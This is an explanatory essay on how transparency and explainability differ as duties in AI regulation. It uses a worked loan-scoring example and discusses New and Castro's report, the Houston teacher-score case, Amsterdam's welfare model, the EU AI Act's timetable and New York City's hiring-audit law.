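# Transparency and explainability in AI regulation: how they differ, and why neither is enough alone

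## What the terms mean, shown on one refused loan

Transparency and explainability are two duties that laws and policies place on organisations that use computer systems to make decisions about people. Transparency means disclosing facts about a system to outsiders, such as its code, data, design or test results, or just the fact that the organisation uses it. Explainability means being able to give a person understandable reasons for a system's outputs or general behaviour. Legislators, campaigners and engineers often use one word when they mean the other, but an organisation can meet either duty while completely failing the other.

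Computer systems now count votes, approve loans, pick taxpayers for audit and grant or deny visas, but the legal tools for overseeing such decisions date from a time when people made them (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, *Accountable Algorithms*, 2017). Outsiders want to know whether an organisation's rule for deciding is lawful and sensible, and whether it applied that rule to them. The organisation that uses a system to make decisions is its operator ("deployer" in the European Union's AI Act), and the organisation that builds the system is its developer ("provider" in the Act). One company can be both.

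New and Castro (2018), in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argue that neither transparency nor explainability works as a general rule. They also discuss confidence measures, which estimate how likely an output is to be correct, and procedural regularity, which means the operator applied the same procedure, fixed in advance, in every case. All four are easier to tell apart when applied to a single decision.

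### One lender, one rule

Take an imaginary lender that scores every application with one formula:

score = 600 − 200 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 10 × (years employed) − 40 × (missed payments)

The debt-to-income ratio is the share of the applicant's income that goes to repaying debts. The lender approves any application that scores 560 or more. Suppose an applicant has a ratio of 0.40, two years in the job and one missed payment. The applicant starts with 600 points, loses 80 for the debt, gains 20 for the job and loses 40 for the missed payment. The final score is 500, so the lender refuses the loan.

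The applicant is 60 points short, and anyone with the formula can work out what would have closed the gap. A clean payment record alone would have raised the score only to 540. Six more years in the job would have been enough, as would a ratio of 0.10 or a clean record combined with a ratio of 0.30. The formula is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation.

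### Why outsiders cannot see in

An applicant who asks what happened can be hindered by secrecy, their own lack of training, or the complexity of the model. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) extend a classification by the researcher Jenna Burrell and criticize writers on algorithms for failing to distinguish these obstacles, which call for different remedies.

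Secrecy can mean that people don't know a score exists, or that they know it exists but not how it works. Operators have reasons for secrecy, some better than others. The formula may be a trade secret, and applicants who knew how much each year of employment counted might exaggerate how long they had worked. A bank manager who uses a private rule of thumb is just as secretive, and Selbst and Barocas point out that none of this is unique to computers.

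Disclosure ends secrecy, but most people lack the expertise to read source code. Kroll and colleagues add that even experts often struggle to predict from the code what a program will do. The lender's formula fits on one line, but the program around it, which fetches credit records and handles joint applications and missing entries, might run to thousands of lines.

Complexity is the obstacle most closely tied to machine learning, in which a program derives its decision rule from a large set of examples. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are too numerous and interdependent for people to inspect in practice, and they name four mathematical properties that affect this. The loan formula is easy to inspect on all four. It is linear, so a missed payment subtracts 40 points whether it is the first or the fifth. It is monotonic, since more debt never raises the score. It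 is continuous, in that a small change in the ratio makes a small change in the score, although the decision itself jumps at 560. And it has only three variables, so a person can run the calculation in their head. A learned model might use 500 variables, with long employment helping some applicants and hurting others depending on the rest of their file.

Even then, developers can disclose a good deal. In *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis on European Union law, Söderlund (2025) separates what can be known about a system from what cannot. Developers of an inscrutable model still know how they prepared the data, what they trained the model to predict and how accurate it was in tests. The model's complexity is therefore a poor excuse for withholding those facts.

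Selbst and Barocas add that a rule can be public, short and legible and still make no sense. Suppose the lender took off 30 points for applications sent after midnight because such borrowers had repaid less often. Nobody could say why the rule should hold, even though everyone could see what it was. Credit scoring has long included milder cases. Warner and Sloan (2021), in *Making Artificial Intelligence Transparent*, cite a history of American credit reporting in which having a telephone at home was among the best predictors of a good borrower. Justifying such a rule requires evidence about how the lender arrived at it, which a description of the rule does not contain.

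### Four ways to check the lender

In the loan case, transparency would mean that the lender hands over the formula and the cut-off, and perhaps also the program and the records it used to choose the numbers 200, 10 and 40. The applicant could then recompute the 500. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) summarises the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing a rule as a whole, knowing the code that carries it out, and knowing what the program did on one particular run. The distinction matters because a refused applicant could have the formula and never learn that the lender's database had listed a stranger's missed payment under their name.

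Explainability would mean that the lender can tell the applicant why it refused the loan. The lender might list the main reasons, here heavy debts relative to income and a missed payment. It might instead give a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, it could say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio had been 0.10. The lender can give either explanation without revealing its formula.

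A confidence measure is a number, or a set of possible answers, that states how sure a system is of an output. The score of 500 is not one, because points on the lender's scale have no fixed meaning as a probability. Suppose, though, that the lender made loans for years before it introduced the cut-off, and that 70 in every 100 borrowers who would have scored about 500 repaid. It could then attach "70% likely to repay" to the application. Such figures are calibrated if they agree with actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the applicants who receive that figure do repay. New and Castro give the example of a bank that screens for fraud: if the system is only 80% confident that a transaction is fraudulent, it can flag the case for human review and leave the payment running. (They also call these measures "confidence intervals", a phrase that statisticians keep for a range of values around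 an estimate.)

An applicant who has read the rule can still wonder whether the lender used it or an employee turned them down on a whim. Procedural regularity addresses this worry. Kroll and colleagues define it as decisions made under "an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case", and they want operators to build systems that can prove it to oversight bodies and the public. Before taking applications, the lender could publish a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes a secret file so that anyone can detect a later change to it. After the refusal, it could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would establish that the committed formula, run on this applicant's data, gives 500, and would reveal nothing else about the formula. The rule can therefore count as announced without being published. New and Castro use the term in a weaker sense, in which the operator applies the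 algorithm the same way each time and examines the outputs. Neither definition requires the rule itself to be fair. A formula that took 100 points off every applicant from one postcode would pass.

| Tool | The applicant gets | The regulator gets | The lender gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The formula and the cut-off, enough to recompute the 500 | The same, with code, past loan records and test results | If it bought the system, the developer's account of what is in it |
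| Explainability | The reasons for this refusal, or what would have changed it | An account of what drives approvals in general | Reasons that staff can compare with the file and with lending policy |
| Confidence measure | An estimated 70% chance of repaying | Past estimates set against actual repayments | A basis for sending doubtful cases to a loan officer |
| Procedural regularity | Proof that the 500 came from the rule everyone faced | The same proof for all applications, without personal data | Evidence that no branch departed from the rule |

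Writers can agree on the four tools but disagree about the columns. New and Castro present all four as ways for an operator to verify that its own system acts as intended, which gives the applicant almost no role. Kroll and colleagues write for oversight authorities and the public. Söderlund separates transparency for individuals from transparency for oversight bodies and links each to different legal provisions.

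### Disclosed, explained, both or neither

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network, a learned model whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, and publishes every weight. Anyone with a computer can now reproduce the applicant's score exactly, but the lender has disclosed its model without giving the applicant a reason for the score. New and Castro quote two policy analysts, Curt Levey and Ryan Hagemann, who say the reasoning lies in the interplay between the weights and the network's architecture and is not written down in the weights or the code. Someone would need a further method to extract the reasons. If the lender had published only its source code, outsiders would have learned even less, because in machine learning, as Kroll and colleagues note, the code shows the learning method but not the rule it produced.

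Credit reporting agencies often do the reverse. Warner and Sloan observe that some, if not all, of the major agencies will explain a person's rating, and an agency can do that while keeping its scoring model secret. If the imaginary lender kept its formula secret but wrote that the debts and the missed payment had counted against the application, the letter would be true and useful. But the applicant could not check that it was true, or tell whether the formula had a fourth term that the letter left out.

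A lender provides both transparency and an explanation if it publishes the formula and sends each refused applicant the calculation for their application, with a sentence on what would have changed the decision. People get neither when they are scored by a company they have never heard of. Selbst and Barocas report that a remarkable number of commercial scores work this way, often because the scoring company's customers are other businesses.

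### Rival usages

New and Castro define transparency as disclosing an algorithm's code, its data or both, and explainability as making algorithms interpretable to end users. They call the two "commonly conflated". One example is Judith Donath, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom they quote asking for "a transparent process". The text and graphics she then describes would provide explainability, because they would help loan applicants, among others, understand how a decision came about.

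Other sources define the terms differently. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), from the law firm Debevoise, uses the narrowest definition of transparency, which is only telling people that they are dealing with an AI tool or AI-generated content. The lender could meet that definition by adding a line at the foot of the letter saying that a computer scored the application. Much European legal writing treats explainability as part of transparency, so transparency includes an account of how a system reasons, along with its purpose, training data and accuracy.

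Computer scientists use the terms in a third way. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, find that technical work treats transparency as a property of the algorithm, close to interpretability, while the law treats it as a quality of the dealings between a system and its users, developers, owners and wider society. They also reserve "explainable" for systems that automatically produce an explanation along with the output. By that standard, the loan formula is interpretable but becomes explainable only when the lender adds a component that puts the relevant weights into words, since a bare list of weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson.

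Warner and Sloan call a system "r-transparent" (transparent for a regulatory purpose) if regulators have an account of its predictions that is good enough for that purpose. Explainability, which they define as the ability to give a human-understandable explanation of any particular prediction, is neither necessary nor sufficient for r-transparency. In the loan example, a regulator who wants to know whether the lender disadvantages young people learns little from the reason "only two years employed", even if it is clear and true, because the problem may be the use of years employed as a stand-in for reliability. And even if nobody could explain a neural network's individual scores, a regulator with a narrower purpose could still learn enough from the training data, the prediction target and the test results.

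Brännström and colleagues extend the idea beyond regulators. They consider a system transparent to a role, such as job candidate, recruiter or auditor, to the degree that that role's legitimate questions can be answered from the system's structure. They set aside whether the person would understand the answer, which is what explainability is about.

From here on, transparency means disclosure and explainability means the capacity to give understandable reasons, and neither includes the other. This distinction is New and Castro's, but disclosure is broader here because a lender could reveal more than code and data. Debevoise's bare notice counts as a small amount of transparency, and what computer scientists call a transparent model is called an interpretable one here. The main reason to separate the terms is that people have to check disclosures and explanations differently. An auditor can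 compare a disclosed formula with the one running on the lender's machines. To check a letter of reasons, the auditor has to find out whether it is faithful, meaning that its reasons actually drove the output, and whether the applicant could understand it. If a statute uses one word for both, a lender can send a readable summary it wrote itself, keep the formula secret and say that it has complied. The accounts tied to a purpose or a role add another test, which is whether the lender has disclosed or explained enough for a particular person to find out what they need to know.

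## The case that neither duty works alone

New and Castro separate disclosure from explanation to argue against requiring either across the whole economy. Their organisation, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology. They published in May 2018, four days before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and hoped other countries would not copy the regulation. In ITIF's press release, Castro warned that policymakers might hold back artificial intelligence by overregulating algorithms.

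New and Castro would have regulators step in when an algorithm causes significant harm, and then judge the operator. Regulators would ask whether the operator had controls to verify that the system worked as intended, and whether it could find and correct harmful results. Penalties would range from little or nothing for harmless accidents to severe sanctions for deliberate injury. Developers would mostly escape penalties, on the reasoning that a biased program hurts nobody until someone uses it. New and Castro also expect market pressure to correct much of the problem. A bank that misjudges borrowers loses money, so it has good reason to fix its model, whereas a court that wrongly refuses parole suffers little for its mistake. They would reserve specific rules for cases like the court's.

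### Eight objections, two of them plainly shared

New and Castro make eight objections to transparency and explainability mandates. Some apply to one duty and some to both.

| Objection | New and Castro's reasoning | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Double standard | People are biased too, yet taxi drivers and employers do not have to publish their reasons | Both |
| Duplication | Existing laws already require reasons for some decisions, such as refusals of credit | Explainability |
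| Illegible code | Even experts cannot reliably tell from code and data what an advanced system does | Transparency |
| Trade secrets | Competitors could copy published software, so companies would invest less in it | Transparency, sometimes explainability |
| Gaming | Website owners who knew Google's early ranking factors filled their pages with hidden text | Transparency |
| Problems left unsolved | Disclosure would not cure filter bubbles, in which people see only content that fits their views | Transparency |
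| Lost accuracy | The most accurate models are often the hardest to explain | Explainability |
| Means and ends | Both duties are only ways of preventing harm | Both |

New and Castro say that the two duties "share many of the same flaws". By their own wording, however, only the double standard and the confusion of means with ends plainly apply to both, and trade secrecy sometimes does. Their summary table hides this, because it puts transparency and explainability mandates in one row with a single list of flaws. A reader of the table could conclude that publishing a model makes it less accurate, but the imaginary lender could publish every weight in its neural network without changing anyone's score. (Duplication is missing from the table. In its place is the charge that mandates discourage organisations from using algorithms at all.)

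Some of the objections do apply more broadly than New and Castro suggest. Explanations can also enable gaming, since a letter telling an applicant that six more years in the job would have secured the loan gives the next applicant a reason to exaggerate. Complexity can make a model hard to explain as well as hard to read. Counted generously, five of the eight objections apply to both duties to some degree.

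Where the flaws differ, though, one duty can make up for the other. A letter explaining the decision can help an applicant who cannot read code, and an auditor with access to the formula can catch a letter that misstates the reasons. An objection to only one of the duties therefore supports combining them as much as it supports dropping both.

### Duplication

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires creditors to tell applicants why they were refused credit, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see their credit reports and dispute errors. New and Castro point out that these laws apply whether or not the creditor uses an algorithm, so a new explanation rule for algorithms would be redundant in lending. They add that a company can avoid a rule that covers only algorithms by having its staff make the decisions.

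This works only for decisions that an older law covers. New and Castro concede that the GDPR goes further, because it covers all algorithmic decisions with legal or significant consequences. The new duty is not redundant for decisions that no older law covers. The loophole exists, but a legislature could close it by extending the duty to human decisions.

The argument that the duties duplicate existing law is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about a double standard. New and Castro object that the duties impose a standard which "simply does not exist for human decisions", but then cite laws that impose it on human lenders and employers. The two claims are compatible if they mean that a duty to give reasons should depend on how much is at stake for the person, not on whether a computer was involved. That position is reasonable, but it supports requiring explanations for high-stakes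 decisions generally.

A similar tension arises over accuracy. New and Castro call a general explainability requirement "essentially a mandate to use less-effective AI". Yet they also write that a creditor who cannot explain why its algorithm refused someone clearly violates the law, and they do not ask Congress to relax that law. In credit, at least, they accept any loss of accuracy that the duty to explain causes.

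The two American credit laws combine the two duties in practice. One gives applicants the reasons for a decision, and the other gives them the data on file. An applicant whose record includes a stranger's missed payment needs both, because the reason alone would look sensible to anyone who had not seen the error.

### Code that experts cannot read

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, had called for public access to the algorithms that organisations use on large collections of data. New and Castro reply that even skilled and well-funded regulators could not reliably learn much from the code of an advanced system. Their main evidence is a dispute over Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down. They quote *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which described expert programmers as "sharply and publicly divided" over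 what a published part of Reddit's ranking algorithm did.

The disputed part is only a few lines long. It gives each post a "hot" score, and higher scores rank first:

hot score = log₁₀(size of net vote) ± (seconds from December 2005 to the time of posting) / 45,000

The net vote is upvotes minus downvotes. The time term is added if the net vote is positive and subtracted if it is negative, and a post with a net vote of zero scores zero. The formula works sensibly among posts with positive net votes, where a post needs ten times as many net votes to match one that appeared twelve and a half hours later.

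Reddit's ranking formula behaves oddly when a post has more downvotes than upvotes. Business Insider's *Two Programmers Claim Reddit's Voting Algorithm Is Flawed* reported a complaint from Ian Greenleaf, a programmer, who compared a year-old post that had two upvotes with a new post that had two downvotes. In December 2013, the old post would have scored about 4,910 and the new one about −5,610. With two upvotes, the new post would have scored about 5,611. A couple of early downvotes could therefore bury a post, and the oldest buried posts ranked above the newer ones. Jonathan Rochkind, a systems librarian, thought the cause was a typo. If the minus sign had applied to the votes instead of the time, the two downvotes would have lowered the new post's score by less than one point.

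A user who appeared to be a Reddit administrator replied that none of this mattered in practice, because the front page would not show a post with a negative total and the page for new posts sorted by date alone. The journalist Fernando Alfonso asked in the title of *Is this voting quirk Reddit's worst flaw or its greatest strength?* whether the behaviour was a fault. But International Business Times reported on a user named Young, who had shown that malicious users could exploit the bug to hide certain content.

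On this evidence, Greenleaf and the apparent administrator agreed about what the formula computed but disagreed about its effect on the site, which depended on how other pages used the score. This is a weaker result than the quotation suggests, and it partly favours disclosure, since outsiders found the quirk by reading code that Reddit had published. Researchers without the code have to guess. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an outside audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, describes the ranking score as "likely" based on recency, comment rate and upvotes.

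Sandvig and colleagues noted that people investigating Reddit had fed data into its published formula and looked at what came out. They recommended testing whole platforms the same way, through audits in which outsiders submit many inputs and compare the outputs. Reading the code may not reveal discrimination, they argued, because a discriminatory program is unlikely to contain a line that openly checks a person's race, and some programs may discriminate only when combined with particular data. They did not conclude that companies should keep their code secret, however. Kroll and colleagues add that having the code can improve testing, because a tester who has it can run every test that an outsider can and can also see which inputs are worth trying.

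Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, is evidence that reading code is an unreliable way to find errors. Kroll and colleagues recount that a common programming error got through an open-source review and went unnoticed for two years, although anyone could read the code. Commercial tools designed to find that type of error also missed it. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* adds that everyone agreed on the right outcome and many businesses had an incentive to avoid problems. By contrast, people who inspect a lending or sentencing program for unfairness may disagree about what a fair result would be.

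New and Castro's other example is Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the health data of 700,000 patients to predict a wide range of diseases. Its developers do not know how it reaches its predictions, so New and Castro see little hope that outsiders could work it out. They use the example only to argue against requiring disclosure of code, but if they are right, requiring the developers to explain a prediction would also achieve little.

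The objection does not count against disclosing what developers still know about an inscrutable model. New and Castro themselves report that Deep Patient predicts disease substantially better than other methods, which someone could have learned only by testing it. The objection is therefore strong against a law that requires disclosure of only code and data, but much weaker against one that also covers test results. It is weaker still for simple systems. New and Castro say that some of the risk scores courts consult in sentencing are fixed and fairly straightforward, so a reader can see which variables count and by how much.

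### Means mistaken for ends

New and Castro think the most fundamental flaw in these proposals is that transparency and explainability are only means of preventing harm. This is a fair warning to regulators who would count the files companies publish without checking whether fewer people are wrongly refused. But confidence measures, procedural regularity and the impact assessments that New and Castro recommend are also means. Being a means counts against a duty only if the duty fails to prevent harm or something else prevents it at less cost. Showing either takes evidence about particular uses, which the objection does not include.

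The argument about filter bubbles has the same gap. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, and Katarina Barley, then justice minister, hoped that transparent algorithms would help people understand how online platforms influence what they see. New and Castro answer that disclosure would more likely help bad actors flood the platforms with misleading material. They also observe that open sentencing software would not remove the racial disparity in American arrests for marijuana possession. Both points may be right, but disclosure can still be worth having as a remedy for secrecy, even if it does not reduce bias in policing.

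Disclosure also serves purposes other than preventing harm. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 set a general rule that government records should be open to the public, and all 50 states have their own public records laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* traces the federal act to alarm at an increasingly secretive administrative state. A citizen who requests a record under the act does not have to show that disclosure would prevent harm. On this view, people are entitled to know how their government makes decisions, even if the records reveal no fault.

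New and Castro accept a similar view for the courts. They cite Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, another think tank, who would require open code for every algorithm that influences judicial decisions because he considers transparency central to the goals of the justice system. New and Castro think there is likely a "compelling public interest" in such scrutiny, even though they expect the code of advanced systems to reveal little. Their position is hard to reconcile with valuing transparency only for the harm it prevents.

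### What New and Castro actually reject

New and Castro argue against blanket mandates, which would apply to algorithms in every sector whatever the stakes. They still include transparency and explainability among their four tools for verification, and they expect most operators to need a combination of the four. They say a verifiable explanation would, in theory, be the most direct check. They suggest that a business without technical staff could let an outside specialist inspect source code under a confidentiality agreement. They would also have public agencies assess the effects of algorithms used in consequential decisions and potentially publish the findings.

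Even New and Castro's preferred scheme depends on disclosure. After a harm, the operator has to show a regulator that it had adequate controls, and it can hardly do that without handing over test results, records or documents. This is transparency in the broad sense, but only the regulator receives it, and only after somebody has noticed the harm. New and Castro describe an online jobs board whose advertising algorithm ignores race but uses postcodes that act as a proxy for it, and they admit that the public, the regulator and even the operator might miss the problem. Job seekers who never see an advertisement may not know they were excluded, so a regulator that relies on complaints may never learn of the harm. Earlier disclosure, perhaps of who was shown which jobs, would give outsiders a way to check for it.

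### Critics who want stronger oversight

Kroll and colleagues, who are computer scientists and legal scholars, also criticize disclosure but do not share New and Castro's enthusiasm for light regulation. They want automated decisions to be accountable to the public and to oversight bodies, but argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They think it is unnecessary where a cryptographic proof can show fairness instead, and insufficient for reasons that go well beyond the difficulty of reading code.

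The same code can behave differently depending on which version of the supporting software is installed or, in some programs, on the time of day. Randomness makes a program even harder to check. Kroll and colleagues imagine a lottery program that gives every entrant a random number and awards the prizes to the lowest numbers. Each run produces different winners, so an official could rerun it until a friend won, and an observer with the code, the list of entrants and the results could not detect this. Records of what the program did offer little protection unless the operator secures them, because people can edit the files. Some systems also revise their own rules after each decision, so a disclosed rule is obsolete before anyone has analysed it.

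Kroll and colleagues also doubt that individuals can police a system by checking their own cases. Someone who benefits from a departure from the rules is unlikely to report it. Someone who sees only their own file cannot tell whether the rule treats one group worse than another, because that requires comparing many people's cases. In the loan example, the refused applicant could recompute the 500 correctly and never discover that the lender had waived the cut-off for its manager's relatives.

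Kroll and colleagues want designers to build accountability into a system from the start, because checks added later are much weaker, whereas New and Castro would direct oversight at operators and let market demand influence developers. New and Castro also hold that greater accuracy often requires a more opaque model, and that regulators should rarely make anyone give up accuracy to avoid opacity. Kroll and colleagues would not ban opaque models, but they describe choosing one over a system that people can interpret and govern as a design decision, which an organisation can be asked to defend.

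In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. They argue that seeing inside a system does not necessarily mean understanding it or being able to govern it. They note that when Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the system could not pinpoint the problem. Disclosure can even hide information, as when an organisation answers a request for records by printing hundreds of reams of paper. It may also change nothing if the exposed party is too powerful to be embarrassed. Their example is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness.

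Ananny and Crawford therefore ask whether demands to look inside the black box are too modest. They want investigators to examine a whole system, including the people who run it, the institutions around it and those it affects, and to consider whether anyone should build it at all. They worry that transparency campaigners ask too little of companies, whereas New and Castro think the campaigners ask too much. Unlike Kroll and colleagues, Ananny and Crawford allow that access to code may be necessary for accountability, though they deny that it is enough. They argue from history and philosophy, and identify ways disclosure can fail without measuring how often it does.

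These two critiques count much more against relying on disclosure than against relying on explanation. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) extend Ananny and Crawford's reasoning to explanations of government algorithms. They find that most work on explaining AI is too technical for lay people, covers the model but not the organisation around it, and is not tied to any chance to change the outcome. An applicant might receive a faultless account of why a benefits system rejected them and still have nobody to appeal to.

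Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow a distinction from the transparency scholar David Heald, who calls transparency nominal when an organisation provides information that its audience cannot understand or use, and effective when the audience can. Their clearest example of effective transparency is Turkopticon, a tool that came from outsiders rather than a disclosure law. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, kept its workers from sharing information about the clients who commissioned the work. Turkopticon let workers see how those clients behaved, especially the ones who treated workers badly. It revealed nothing about Amazon's code, but it put workers in touch with one another, and they used it to press together for better jobs.

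## The case for disclosure, and what disclosure laws have produced

The case for disclosure is that people can challenge bad treatment only if they know about it. Turkopticon's users could press for better treatment only because they knew which clients treated workers badly. Likewise, someone who does not know that a system scored them cannot ask for a correction, and no lawyer or journalist can ask on their behalf. Enforcing other laws also depends on access to the facts. Job seekers who lose out because of a proxy for race, as on the jobs board that New and Castro describe, will rarely have the evidence to bring a discrimination claim.

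Supporters of disclosure can argue that publishing code helps people even though most cannot read it, because experts can check it for them. Most shareholders don't study a company's accounts, but they benefit because analysts do. Similarly, one skilled reader who finds an error in a published lending formula helps every applicant the error affected, while a letter explaining a decision helps only the person who receives it.

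Freedom of information law rests on the public's claim to know how government makes decisions. That claim is all the stronger because people cannot choose a different tax authority or welfare office, whereas a borrower who distrusts one lender can try another. If an agency buys its scoring system from a company that keeps it secret for commercial reasons, the people affected by a government decision may be unable to find out how it was made.

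### The scores that Houston's teachers could not check

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered a Texas school district's practice of rating teachers partly by scores from a private company, SAS. The company's software estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS treated its algorithms and code as trade secrets. The district neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them.

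The teachers argued that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair chance to contest such a decision. The judge let that claim proceed to trial. He reasoned that a typing error in the data or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that a teacher had no meaningful way to find out. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

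The case is weaker support for publishing code than it first appears. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. The judge also did not think the constitution entitled the teachers to SAS's secrets. If secret scores made a fair hearing impossible, the remedy was to stop using them for dismissals while letting SAS keep its secrets. Houston therefore supports a rule that public bodies should not use a score against people if they cannot let those people check it.

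### Amsterdam's open experiment

Amsterdam tried to do the opposite of Houston. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city built to select welfare applications for closer investigation. The city chose an interpretable model with 15 inputs and left out nationality, gender and age. It consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit claimants, and it tested the model for bias. The city later gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on its performance.

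In early tests the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap. When the city then tried the model on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

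The model was simple enough to read, but nobody could have found the second bias just by reading it. The bias appeared only when the city compared wrongly flagged applications across groups, so most of the credit belongs to the city's own testing. Disclosure let outsiders check the city's account, and it gave the claimants' council, which opposed the project, a chance to object before the model went into use. But Amsterdam disclosed all this voluntarily, while disclosure laws mostly have to work on organisations that would prefer not to disclose.

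### Who receives what

Disclosure laws differ most in who receives the information. A notice to a job applicant and a technical file for a regulator both count as transparency, but neither reader would get much from the other's document.

| What the organisation provides | Who receives it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | The person dealing with it | AI Act, Article 50; New York City's Local Law 144 |
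| Documents about the system | Operators, and companies that build on a model | AI Act, Article 13 and part of Article 53 |
| Technical files or incident reports | Regulators and other authorities | AI Act, part of Article 53; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |
| Published information | Everyone | Training-data summaries under Article 53; safety frameworks under SB 53 and RAISE; audit results under Local Law 144 |

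Article 50 of the AI Act mainly concerns notice. Developers must ensure that people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, and must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text. Operators must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. None of this would help the refused loan applicant, who never dealt with the scoring system directly. Article 26, however, requires operators to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or assist decisions about them.

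The high-risk uses that the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny people a loan. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them clear enough for operators to interpret the output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. If the imaginary lender had bought its scoring system, it would receive these instructions, but the applicant would not. (Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation, which the next section covers.)

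Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep a technical file that regulators can request, give documentation to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

These duties do not all apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready and compliance had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected. The law firm Steptoe sets out the resulting dates:

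| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 53, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 50, notice and marking | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50, marking the output of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 13 and other high-risk duties, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

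Europe therefore has no record yet of how Article 13 works in practice. The provision on telling people about high-risk decisions also does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act gives loan applicants no right to learn that a machine scored their application, although they can now learn that a customer-service chatbot is a machine.

The two American state laws cover only developers of the most advanced models, and they concern catastrophic risks, not decisions about individuals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing such risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe, as far as they safely can, the kind of information they removed and why. New York's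 RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Both laws are too new to have produced much evidence.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, has a longer record. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also post the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

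The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a page from a company in the auditing business, gives the formula:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.40 complies by publishing that number, although other laws may still apply.

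*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, recruited 155 students to act as job seekers and check what employers were publishing. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and asked the employers about anything missing. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had posted both. The share with an audit was only slightly higher among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 of which had posted one.

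The study probably missed some disclosures. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, who tend to take professional jobs.

The bigger problem is that each employer decides whether the law covers its own hiring, so 18 out of 391 is not a compliance rate. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same product and only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

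When the researchers found no audit, they could not tell whether the employer used no such tool, considered itself exempt or was breaking the law. They call this "null compliance". The city keeps no central list that could show which explanation was true.

The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search.

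Employers have a reason to withhold bad audits. The researchers put the theoretical maximum penalty under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a bad audit would be evidence in one. Disclosure is valuable partly because it helps people enforce other laws, but that gives the organisations with the worst results the strongest reason to withhold them. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad audits. If employers were doing so, the published ratios would make the tools look fairer than they are, and a reader could end up worse informed than someone who had seen no audits.

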